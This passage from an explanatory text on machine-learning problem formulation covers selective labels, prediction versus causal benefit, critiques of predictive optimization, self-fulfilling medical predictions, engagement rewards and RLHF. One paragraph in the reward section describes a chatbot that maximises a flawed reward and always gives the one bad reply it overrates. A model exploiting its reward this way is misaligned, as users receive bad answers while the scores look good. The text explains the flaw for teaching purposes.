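The sepsis labels depended on what staff did. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a sample for culture and given antibiotics, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected counted as not having sepsis. In other settings, a label exists only if somebody makes a particular decision. This problem, called selective labels, also affected the sales employer, the coeliac team and the court that jails defendants. A bank has it too, because it only learns whether people repay if it lends to them.

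Suppose 1,000 people with identical applications ask a bank for a loan. The bank lends to 250 of them, and 125 repay. One model predicts that everybody will repay, and another predicts that nobody will. Each is correct for 125 of the 250 borrowers. If all 750 rejected applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 125 of the 1,000 people and the second for 875. If none would have repaid, the figures are reversed. The bank's records are the same in both cases, so the bank can't tell which model is more accurate for all 1,000 applicants, even with records of a million more applications handled the same way.

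These proportions come from Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, who calculates what an analyst can conclude by limiting how far the hidden cases may differ from the observed ones. If p₁ is the chance of repayment among borrowers and p₀ the chance among similar rejected applicants, the limit Γ requires

(1/Γ) · p₁/(1 − p₁) ≤ p₀/(1 − p₀) ≤ Γ · p₁/(1 − p₁).

With Γ = 1, rejected applicants would have repaid as often as similar borrowers, and the bank can calculate each model's error exactly. With Γ = 2, between 250 and 500 of the 750 would have repaid, and each model makes between 375 and 625 errors. The range is narrower than before, but the bank still can't tell which model is better. It also has to justify its choice of Γ with knowledge from outside its records.

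Retraining on new data can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that can be restated in terms of loans. Of every 100 applicants, 90 have no degree and 10 have one, and all 100 would repay. The model has a single weight, which ranges from zero, where the bank accepts everyone, to some maximum in favour of graduates. If the weight starts even slightly above zero, the bank lends only to graduates. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes the weight to its maximum, however high that is. The bank never learns that the 90 applicants it rejected would also have repaid. If it had everyone's outcomes, the best weight would be zero.

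Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the bank keep rejected applicants in the training data. The bank sets a lower and an upper limit on each rejected applicant's chance of repayment, then trains the model against roughly the worst case within those limits. They prove that this keeps the model within a certain distance of the one the bank would get with complete labels, and in their lending experiments the two models performed about equally well. The guarantee depends on the limits, however, and limits of 0% and 100% guarantee little, even though they always contain the true chance.

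Sometimes the missing outcomes are recorded somewhere else. A hospital, for example, can link records to find out what happened to patients who went to other providers for later care. Mansouri shows how to choose which cases to look up first, favoring those whose outcome is most uncertain and would most change the measured size of the model's large errors, relative to the cost of finding out. In a test that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this way removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for a random choice. Looking up records doesn't help when the outcome never occurred, as with the repayments of a person who never got a loan.

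Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) show in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that some conclusions hold whatever the missing outcomes are. Their method first assumes that the current algorithm would have been right about every missing case. If an alternative algorithm still makes fewer errors in each of two groups, and its decisions are at least as evenly spread between them, then it is better under any other assumption about the missing outcomes. This result applies to yes-or-no outcomes and particular measures of accuracy and fairness. If the alternative doesn't meet both conditions, it usually remains unclear which algorithm is better.

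Exact answers require assuming that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among people with the same recorded facts, those with a known outcome are no different from the rest. This assumption fails if a judge reacts to something in court that isn't on file. Both approaches also exclude kinds of people with no recorded outcomes, so they can't help someone every bank has always refused. Liu and colleagues are still developing software and practical applications.

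Differences between decision-makers provide some evidence about people on whom they would disagree. If two judges get similar cases, the more lenient judge's records show how defendants behave when released, including some whom the stricter judge would have jailed. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation method that uses such differences, and Arnold, Dobbie and Hull developed methods based on natural experiments for bail decisions in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020). These methods can't reveal much about defendants whom every judge would jail.

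### Asking experts to guess

Of the 2,497 cardiac arrest patients studied by Shen and colleagues, 1,429 died in circumstances that left it unclear whether they could have recovered. In many cases, doctors had withdrawn life support because they expected a poor outcome. If developers count all these deaths as failures to recover, a model mostly learns to predict when doctors withdraw life support. Leaving these patients out means testing the model only on people whose prospects were easier to establish.

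The researchers used a third source, an earlier study in which at least three experts had read a summary of each case and estimated the chance of recovery with continued treatment. Two neural networks ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the second's by 5. Comparing the networks only by their AUCs on known outcomes would not have revealed this difference.

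The second network has drawbacks too. Shen and colleagues trained it to match the experts, so it gave far too low a chance of recovery to many patients who did recover. For patients with known outcomes, the mean squared error of its probabilities was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first network and 0.25 for answering "50%" for everyone. The experts could also only estimate what would have happened. If they share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, a model that agrees with them will repeat it.

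### Where does the system end?

Suppose a team solves all these problems and builds a tool that recommends jail for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. By that measure, the tool treats the groups equally. Judges follow every recommendation to detain, but they also jail some of the people the tool would release: 4 of the 80 in the first group and 16 of the 80 in the second. The court therefore jails 24 people from the first group and 36 from the second.

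Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of mistake the *framing trap*, in which developers want a whole system to be fair but model only part of it. They distinguish three boundaries. The narrowest contains only the algorithm and how well it links features to labels, so developers can't ask within it whether the algorithm is fair. A wider one lets them question the data, as researchers did when they replaced medical costs with illness. The widest includes the people and institutions that act on the output. A promise that a tool will keep racial disparity below some percentage holds only if judges use its thresholds as intended. Selbst and colleagues note that judges may defer to a score too readily, depart from it in biased ways or ignore it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024) links judges' use of the scores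 to their concerns about legitimacy, which testing the tool alone would not measure.

The other four traps are portability (reusing a tool in a social setting it was not designed for), formalism (treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of an idea such as fairness), the ripple effect (overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it) and solutionism (assuming the best answer must involve technology).

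A developer could reply that a wider boundary makes the problem unmanageable. Modeling judges requires data about them, and their decisions may depend on prosecutors, jail space and recent crime news. Each addition brings more assumptions, with no obvious place to stop. Selbst and colleagues themselves describe abstraction as essential to computer science and accept that a tool fitted to one court may not work in another. Including more people can also take a lot of work. The cardiac arrest study relied on more than 4,200 expert assessments, and Shen and colleagues don't expect every hospital to collect them.

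This is a good argument against trying to model everything, but a court can measure what happens at the outer boundary without a theory of how judges think. In the example above, it only has to count the people in jail from each group. Selbst and colleagues suggest where to stop when they name release, bail and detention as the outcomes by which to judge fairness. The count requires a trial period, because judges can't respond to a tool that isn't in use, and it wouldn't explain why the groups differ. It would still show the court that it has a problem, which the tool's own test results would not.

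### Predicting judges and finding missing deaths

A team can also change whom the system makes predictions about. In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) argue that fairness research should pay more attention to those in power. Their title comes from a debate about this in anthropology, and their case study is pretrial risk assessment, which usually predicts a defendant's "failure to appear" in court. *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process*, an unsigned project document, describes a tool that instead predicts a judge's "failure to adhere" to the US Constitution by setting unaffordable bail without due process.

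The developers counted a failure whenever a bail decision led to more than 48 hours in jail. In that jurisdiction, a judge must set bail within 24 hours of arrest and review it if the defendant is still in jail 24 hours later. The developers also searched the web for the judges' age, marital status and education, because courts collect such facts about defendants but not about judges. This formulation largely avoids selective labels, because a court can record how long it holds any defendant, whereas it can observe missed hearings only among the defendants it releases.

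The label has its own weakness, since a judge who reviewed the bail properly and decided to keep it would still count as having failed. The project document reports an AUC of 0.79 and calls this a substantial improvement on existing tools, citing an accuracy of 65% for COMPAS and an AUC of 0.664 for the Public Safety Assessment. But the COMPAS comparison sets an AUC against an accuracy, and both existing tools predict different events from the new model, so the figures don't show that the new model is better made. The project also depended on the institution it was studying. The state halted the original study because it considered questions about judges' behaviour too politically risky, and the researchers later reused the data for the tool.

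Activists who record feminicide, the gender-related killing of women, start from people whom official records leave out. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* describes how they respond to missing data by producing "counterdata". Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, designed datasets and models with such activists. The models look for news articles that report a feminicide, so the unit is an article. Activists can use what the models find to add cases to their own records, which leaves them to decide whom to count.

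In *News as Data for Activists*, Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues describe news articles as an important source for recording social phenomena. However, Queen Mary University of London notes that media coverage downplays feminicide, and that efforts to address the violence neglect some of the women it most affects, including indigenous, trans and low-income women. Models that search news articles cannot find a killing that no reporter covered.

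## When is prediction the wrong formulation?

A court that knows who is likely to miss a hearing still has to choose between jail, supervision and a text-message reminder. Even a model with the right target and population doesn't show which of these would work. A forecast is enough for some decisions, but others depend on what difference an action would make, which is a separate quantity and takes different data to estimate.

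### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains the distinction between prediction and causation with two decisions about rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella only needs to know the chance of rain, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. A policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which even a perfect forecast wouldn't show.

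Both decisions fit one equation. If D is the decision, Y the outcome and π(D, Y) the payoff, the effect of a small change in D is

dπ/dD = ∂π/∂D + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂D).

The first term is what the action is worth for a given outcome. An umbrella is worth a lot if it rains and is a nuisance if it doesn't, so calculating this term requires a forecast of Y. The second term is how much the action changes the outcome, ∂Y/∂D, multiplied by how much the outcome matters, ∂π/∂Y. Estimating ∂Y/∂D requires *causal inference*, the methods for working out what an action changes, such as randomised trials. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first is zero for the rain dance, which is worth nothing apart from any rain it brings.

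Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many important decisions resemble the umbrella decision, and that economists had neglected them. Their main example is hip and knee replacement among people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. In their data, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues excluded deaths in the first month because the operation itself may have caused some of them, which would have made the second term relevant again.

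Kleinberg and colleagues' model used 3,305 facts from earlier insurance claims. Of the 10% of patients it rated most likely to die, 24% died in that period. The researchers estimate that giving these patients' operations to other eligible people would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

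Suppose an outreach programme for people at risk of losing their homes has one place left. Person A's risk is 0.90 without help and 0.88 with it. Person B's risk is 0.50 without help and 0.20 with it. A model that predicts risk perfectly ranks A first. But helping A lowers the expected number of people who lose their homes by only 0.02, while helping B lowers it by 0.30, which is 15 times as much.

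More accurate risk predictions can't solve this, because the model already predicts both risks correctly. Ranking by risk works if the benefit of help rises with the risk. If help cut everybody's risk by a third, A's risk would fall by 0.30 and B's by about 0.17, so A would be the better choice. If help cut everybody's risk by the same amount, the total benefit would be the same whoever got the place. An organisation that ranks by risk to do the most good is therefore assuming that its help benefits people at higher risk more, whether or not it has evidence for this. It might also choose A on moral grounds, because A is in greater danger, even if helping A does less good.

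### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that predictive optimization goes wrong partly because developers treat good predictions as if they were good decisions. They define the term as using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition covers a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades, but not one that applies fixed rules, imitates its admissions officers' past decisions or ranks high schools instead of applicants.

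Developers usually promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to these promises and argue that technical changes can't easily resolve them.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, which tutoring won't prevent |
| The target differs from the intended outcome | Police can record arrests but not all crimes |
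| The training data differ from the place of use | In some areas that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so the tool leads to too much detention |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model with two features predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Changing the algorithm can't fix disparities between groups | Adjusting hiring scores does nothing about sexual harassment at work |
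| Giving people a real chance to appeal uses up the time saved | A fault gave some families in Allegheny County the wrong risk scores, and they had no way to find out |
| People adapt to the measure | A plan to allocate kidneys by predicted survival after a transplant would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance |

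Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples of predictive optimization from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight consequential ones that were still in use. The eight were COMPAS, the Allegheny child welfare tool, HireVue (job applicants), EAB Navigate (student dropout), Upstart (loans), Facebook's suicide prediction, Velogica (life insurance) and Optum's ImpactPro, which they identify as the algorithm that predicted patients' costs.

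Wang and colleagues found some evidence for every objection in every system. However, the evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, including all seven for Velogica. They attribute this to secretive companies and a shortage of research. That is plausible, but the reliance on partial evidence makes the pattern less impressive than it looks. Such evidence can come from a closely related system or from their own analysis, so an objection that follows from how all such systems work would count as partly supported for every system, however well a particular one performed.

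Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify a system before using it, instead of critics having to prove harm afterwards. The presumption can be overcome, for example when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the narrower claim that a set of concerns causes predictive optimization to "fail on its own terms".

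Wang and colleagues also dispute the surgery example. About four of every five patients denied an operation would be denied it because of a wrong prediction, and patients who are equally likely to die may not benefit equally from a new hip. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the second point by checking signs of how much patients needed surgery, such as physical therapy and doctor visits for joint pain, and they found no significant variation with predicted risk. The first point is harder to answer with data, because it depends on how many wrongly postponed operations are acceptable to prevent one futile operation. Wang and colleagues say their objection would be weaker if the plan covered only the riskiest 1% of patients.

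### Compared with whom?

A flawed algorithm may still do better than whoever would otherwise decide. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* uses the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a model, such as following priority rules or leaving the decision to its staff. Objections to prediction that apply equally to these alternatives are not reasons to prefer the alternatives.

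Kleinberg and four colleagues made this comparison for bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which circulated as a draft from 2015. According to 2016 slides from Stanford Graduate School of Business, which use figures from the draft, the crime rate is 18.7% under the judges' decisions and 14.5% under the algorithm's, and the algorithm might instead reduce prison populations by nearly 40%.

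Jailing people before trial is unusually similar to carrying an umbrella. A person in a cell can't miss a hearing or commit a crime outside, so jail removes whatever risk that person would have posed. Until the trial, ranking people by risk is therefore the same as ranking them by the benefit of jailing them. The comparison fails after the trial, because the decision may change how people behave. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that higher bail can make reoffending more likely.

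The bail study also faces biased arrest records and selective labels, the usual difficulties with court data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites the study as an example of testing a conclusion against several recorded outcomes, which makes the conclusion more credible. But a judge may care about things that none of those outcomes measures.

A real court would also give the score to a judge, who could ignore it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state moved from judges' discretion to an algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. It adds that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from the effects of wider reforms.

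Other comparisons have been less favourable to algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which COMPAS predicted no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. The bail study compared a different algorithm with the decisions of working judges, so the two findings don't conflict. They also cite research in Allegheny County that found larger racial disparities in a tool's recommendations than in those made before the tool was introduced. A court or agency therefore needs to compare its own staff with the particular tool it means to use.

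### What did prediction add in Wisconsin?

An algorithm that predicts better than people may still not help anybody. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which the state launched in 2012, is one of the few cases where we can check whether it does. The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time, then labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to attend to the high-risk pupils first.

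*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 eighth graders. The prediction system ranked them well by their risk of not graduating on time, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk ones. But the scores were racially biased. In groups where 80% of pupils graduated, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and other pupils close to 0.60, so a school that started with the lowest scores would reach the White pupils first.

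Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just above and just below a cutoff, to test whether the labels helped. Comparing all high-risk pupils with the rest would have been misleading, because the rest were more likely to graduate anyway. A pupil gets the high-risk label if the upper estimate of their chance of graduating is below 78.5%. Pupils at 78.4% and 78.6% are almost alike, but only those at 78.4% get the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to the label and whatever help came with it.

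Labeling students high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the labels may have helped a lot or not at all.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about schools and districts, such as school size and local income. Of the 11% of pupils whom the first model rated riskiest, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% for the second model. If help raises every pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, both lists lead to the same number of extra graduates. A list based on schools is cheaper to make, and it suits measures such as smaller classes, which a school can't give to one pupil at a time. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting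 whole schools or districts was "much more actionable".

This argument depends on help having the same effect on everyone. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so a list of 11% of them would have 7,150 pupils, and a 5-point rise in their graduation rate would mean about 358 extra graduates, whichever list was used. But if help works only for one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time, the lists give different results. The individual list contains about 2,790 such pupils and the school-based list about 2,290, so the gains would be about 349 and 286 graduates, a difference of about 63 a year in favor of individual scores. The study's estimates are too uncertain to show which assumption is more accurate.

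Perdomo and colleagues point out that the school-based list also misses struggling pupils in good schools. The list works as well as it does because Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income, and the researchers caution against assuming it would work as well in a place like New York City.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the data and the advising together, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

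### Better predictions or more places

Perdomo and colleagues conclude that Wisconsin can already find the pupils who need help fairly easily, and that its main difficulty is finding help that works. The state might therefore do more good by spending money on help than on a better model. Perdomo also studied this trade-off mathematically in 2023. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, he found that when resources are very scarce, adding more typically does more good than targeting the existing ones better.

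The larger a programme is, the more a small improvement in prediction is worth compared with a few extra places. If a programme has k places and a share p of them go to people who benefit, it helps kp people. With 20 places and p = 0.6, it helps 12. Two more places, filled equally well, would help another 1.2 people on average, and a better model would have to raise p to 0.66 to match that. With 2,000 places, raising p from 0.6 to 0.6006 would help as many people as adding two places. The choice between adding places and improving the model also depends on cost, since a place with a dedicated nurse could cost more than a modest improvement to a model.

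Sometimes no amount of effort will produce a better model. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers used a long-running survey to predict outcomes such as eviction, layoffs and school grades. Machine learning models did about as well as simple benchmarks built on a few well-chosen facts. Later interviews with participants suggested that much of what had shaped their lives was missing from the survey.

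### When a good score hides harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients while its test score improves. In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer to relieve their symptoms. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though they benefit most from it because fast-growing tumours respond better.

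To see what happens to the AUC, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy does not change how many patients with slow-growing tumours survive.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

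Twenty more people die within six months. The AUC rises because the two groups now differ more, which makes survival easier to predict. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better.

A model's measured accuracy can also fall because its use helps patients. Suppose that, without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a preventive drug. If the drug halves that group's risk, it prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The hospital might withdraw the model because of the lower AUC, even though using it was saving lives.

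Checking calibration doesn't show whether a model helps or harms patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, and only 30% do, which is a warning sign. But the heart-attack model also becomes miscalibrated, because its patients do better than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated before and after its introduction only if it hasn't changed any treatment that affects outcomes. They recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

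The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one. Simulations produced the same kind of harm with treatment effects of ordinary size. Because van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data, their results show that such harm is possible but not how common it is.

Self-fulfilling predictions can also stop doctors from learning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) imagines a hospital that denies ECMO, a form of life support that does the work of the lungs, to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the technology later improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital wouldn't find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that a prediction can obstruct learning even when it changes no outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died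 anyway, the death looks the same as one they could have prevented.

As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves the model with less to learn from and requires knowing which outcomes were influenced.

### Putting the decision into the formulation

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* proposes that developers include the decision in the formulation from the start. Besides the features X and the outcome Y, they record the decision D and distinguish the outcome without help, Y(0), from the outcome with help, Y(1). They can then choose which quantity to estimate. The table applies this to the outreach example and assumes the programme previously helped everyone like B and nobody like A.

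| Quantity | Meaning | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| E[Y given X] | the risk in past records, whatever help people got | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| E[Y(0) given X] | the risk without help | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| E[Y(0) − Y(1) given X] | how much help lowers the risk | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Ordinary supervised learning estimates the first row, which understates B's risk because the records include the effect of past help. The same target specification bias made asthma look protective. The second row gives the risk a forecast should report, and suits a programme that aims to help whoever is in most danger. The third row suits a programme that aims to prevent as many bad outcomes as it can.

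A forecast is enough if the action doesn't affect the outcome, as with the umbrella, or if the action works so well for everyone that differences between people hardly matter. In Los Angeles, researchers predict who will become homeless so that the county can offer them cash. If the payments are large enough to keep nearly all of these people housed, the county only needs to know who is at risk.

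A risk score that suits one action may not suit another. Cook County, Illinois, once used scores from the Public Safety Assessment to recommend *supervised release*, which there means electronic monitoring. Jail prevents missed hearings, but monitoring may not. In an analysis of the county's data, monitoring appeared to reduce missed hearings somewhat more among riskier defendants, but its estimated effect also varied by race and was largest on average for White non-Hispanic defendants. Ranking by risk therefore didn't reliably identify the people for whom monitoring made the most difference. Ranking by effect could create its own fairness problems, and the analysis was too limited to support a new policy.

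An American programme required unemployed people to use employment and training services if a model predicted that they would spend a long time on benefits. Researchers improved the predictions, but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

Estimating benefits is harder than estimating risk. The records must include people who got help and similar people who didn't, and must cover every factor that influenced both who got help and how they fared. A randomised trial meets these conditions by design, but old case files often don't. Developers also can't check an estimate against the actual benefit for any one person, because they can't observe how the same person fares both with and without help.

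Even a tool that estimates the right quantity can have little effect. In one large pilot, randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that suggested the job programme with the largest estimated benefit for each client, but largely ignored it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* therefore recommends evaluating how predictions change decisions and how those decisions change outcomes, as well as how accurate the predictions are.

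### Deciding not to build

Teams that abandon a project usually try to build it first, as the car-loan and coeliac teams did. Several of the arguments above are reasons to stop sooner. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* advises organisations to discuss goals and risks with the people involved before looking at any data, and to ask whether a system is worth its full cost, including maintenance. If they want to rank people by how much they would benefit, they first need evidence that the benefit differs between people. The Wisconsin study suggests that a lack of effective help to offer is another reason to stop.

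Wang and colleagues turn their seven objections into 27 questions for developers, and argue that developers who can't answer them satisfactorily should not be allowed to proceed. They also describe alternatives to prediction. One is to act on the problem directly, such as by reminding defendants of their court dates, which research has found reduces missed hearings. Another is a partial lottery, which sets a minimum standard and chooses at random among those who meet it. This could suit research grants or college places, where nobody can predict success well, but it would be a poor way to set bail.

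A third alternative is to rank broad categories of people. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities gave priority to groups such as health workers and older people, rather than ranking individuals by their predicted risk of death. Age was used partly to predict risk, but health workers came early both because they were exposed to the virus and because many people felt they had earned it. The public could understand these rules and argue about them, and individuals could work out roughly when their turn would come. But such rules can be crude, and well-organised groups may lobby for higher priority.

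Some organisations have rejected or withdrawn predictive tools. The kidney proposal never took effect, partly because of the incentive it would have created and partly because its AUC was only 0.68. Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after criticism of the similar one in Allegheny County. The health software company Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals had used, after a study measured its AUC at 0.63. Epic had claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

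An agency that withdraws a tool still has to make the decision the tool was used for. Many American cities used a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people should get housing first. After evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, its developer, OrgCode, announced that cities should phase it out. Those cities still have too few homes, and without the questionnaire they may fall back on first come, first served or on caseworkers' discretion. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed predictive system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

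## How is a goal turned into a reward or a rating?

When a health plan trains a model to predict costs, its records already contain the actual costs. For a system that acts, such as one that chooses the next post to show or writes a reply, nobody has recorded the right action for every situation. Developers instead supply a rule that gives each action a score, called the *reward*. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, receives their rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that scored well. The reward replaces the target variable and, like the target variable, is a proxy for what the developers want.

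Supervised learning averages its errors over a fixed set of records. Training on a reward makes

E[r(x, a)]

as large as possible, where x is the situation, a is the action the system chooses and r is the reward. The actions in this average change as the system changes, so small flaws in the reward can have large effects. Imagine a reward that correctly scores 999 of the 1,000 replies a chatbot could give and rates one bad reply above all the others. Anyone who tests it on randomly chosen replies will find it 99.9% accurate, but a chatbot that maximises it will give the bad reply every time.

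### LinkedIn's emails

LinkedIn had a milder version of this problem, which Amironesei and colleagues describe using TWIML AI's interview with the company's director of AI, *Problem Formulation for Machine Learning with Romer Rosales*. LinkedIn wanted members to participate more in the site, so it sent them frequent emails. The emails raised participation but also drew complaints. The team then changed the goal to "valuable engagement", meaning connections that members find worthwhile over a longer period, and weighed several competing measures instead of maximising one.

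A simple version of such a trade-off would send an email only if

P(visit) − λ · P(complaint) > 0,

where λ is the number of visits that one complaint cancels out. An email with a 10% chance of a visit and a 1% chance of a complaint goes out if λ is 5 but not if it is 20. Records of visits and complaints don't contain λ, so somebody at the company has to choose it.

According to The Independent's *LinkedIn responds to complaints about too many emails*, LinkedIn cut four of every ten emails and said that complaints halved. Digital Trends' *LinkedIn says it has a new plan for cutting email output* later reported that output had halved and complaints had fallen by 65%. Complaints per email therefore fell by about 17% on the first figures and 30% on the second. Cutting emails at random would have reduced total complaints but not complaints per email, so LinkedIn seems to have cut the more annoying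 ones. The figures don't show whether members got more value from the site. Digital Trends also mentions a users' lawsuit over a related matter that cost LinkedIn millions of dollars, so the company had other reasons to change course.

The emails can also change what a click means. If members who get ten a day stop opening them, the remaining clicks come from the most patient members, and a model trained on those clicks learns little about everyone else.

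### What people click and what they say they want

Recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each user, mostly use engagement as their reward. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* notes that engagement dominates even at public-interest news organisations such as the BBC. Designers have to express what they value through low-level data such as clicks, but a person may click on something because it is important or because it is sensational.

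In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement to users' own judgements. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users. For each user, they collected tweets that the site's engagement-based algorithm had selected and the most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about both sets, including whether they wanted to see such tweets.

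Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of the most recent political tweets. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of political tweets. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what people wanted in general but a poor one for politics, a difference that an average over all tweets would have hidden.

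Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by users' stated preferences. The resulting feeds contained less anger and hostility towards the other side, but they may also have reinforced echo chambers. The study only re-ranked tweets already collected, so nobody used such a feed long enough to show how it would change their behaviour. People may also say they want what they think they ought to want. Asking them still has the advantage that they can object to a post they couldn't resist reading.

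A ranking also affects what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, writers have a reason to produce more of them, and the algorithm then chooses from an angrier set of posts. Comparing two feeds at a single moment can't capture this effect.

### How to train a model to "be helpful"

Chatbot developers usually start from a vague goal, such as "be helpful". A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Each step requires a choice about what "helpful" means. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's use of the method.

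OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rate the answers, and they agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons. On the rest, which answer was rated better depended on which contractor rated it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, including the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions.

OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. When they were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. OpenAI therefore trained the model on one definition of a good answer and evaluated it on another. Under either definition, raters judged an answer soon after reading it, so they could see whether medical advice was clear and polite but not whether the patient who followed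 it got better.

The next step turns the rankings into numbers. The second model, called a *reward model*, gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores with the formula

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

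This formula measures only differences between answers, so it can't show that both are bad. It also puts all raters on one scale. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a reassuring one, the blunt answer leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The lead would be the same if every rater were unsure and picked the blunt answer 60% of the time, even though no minority would then have a different taste.

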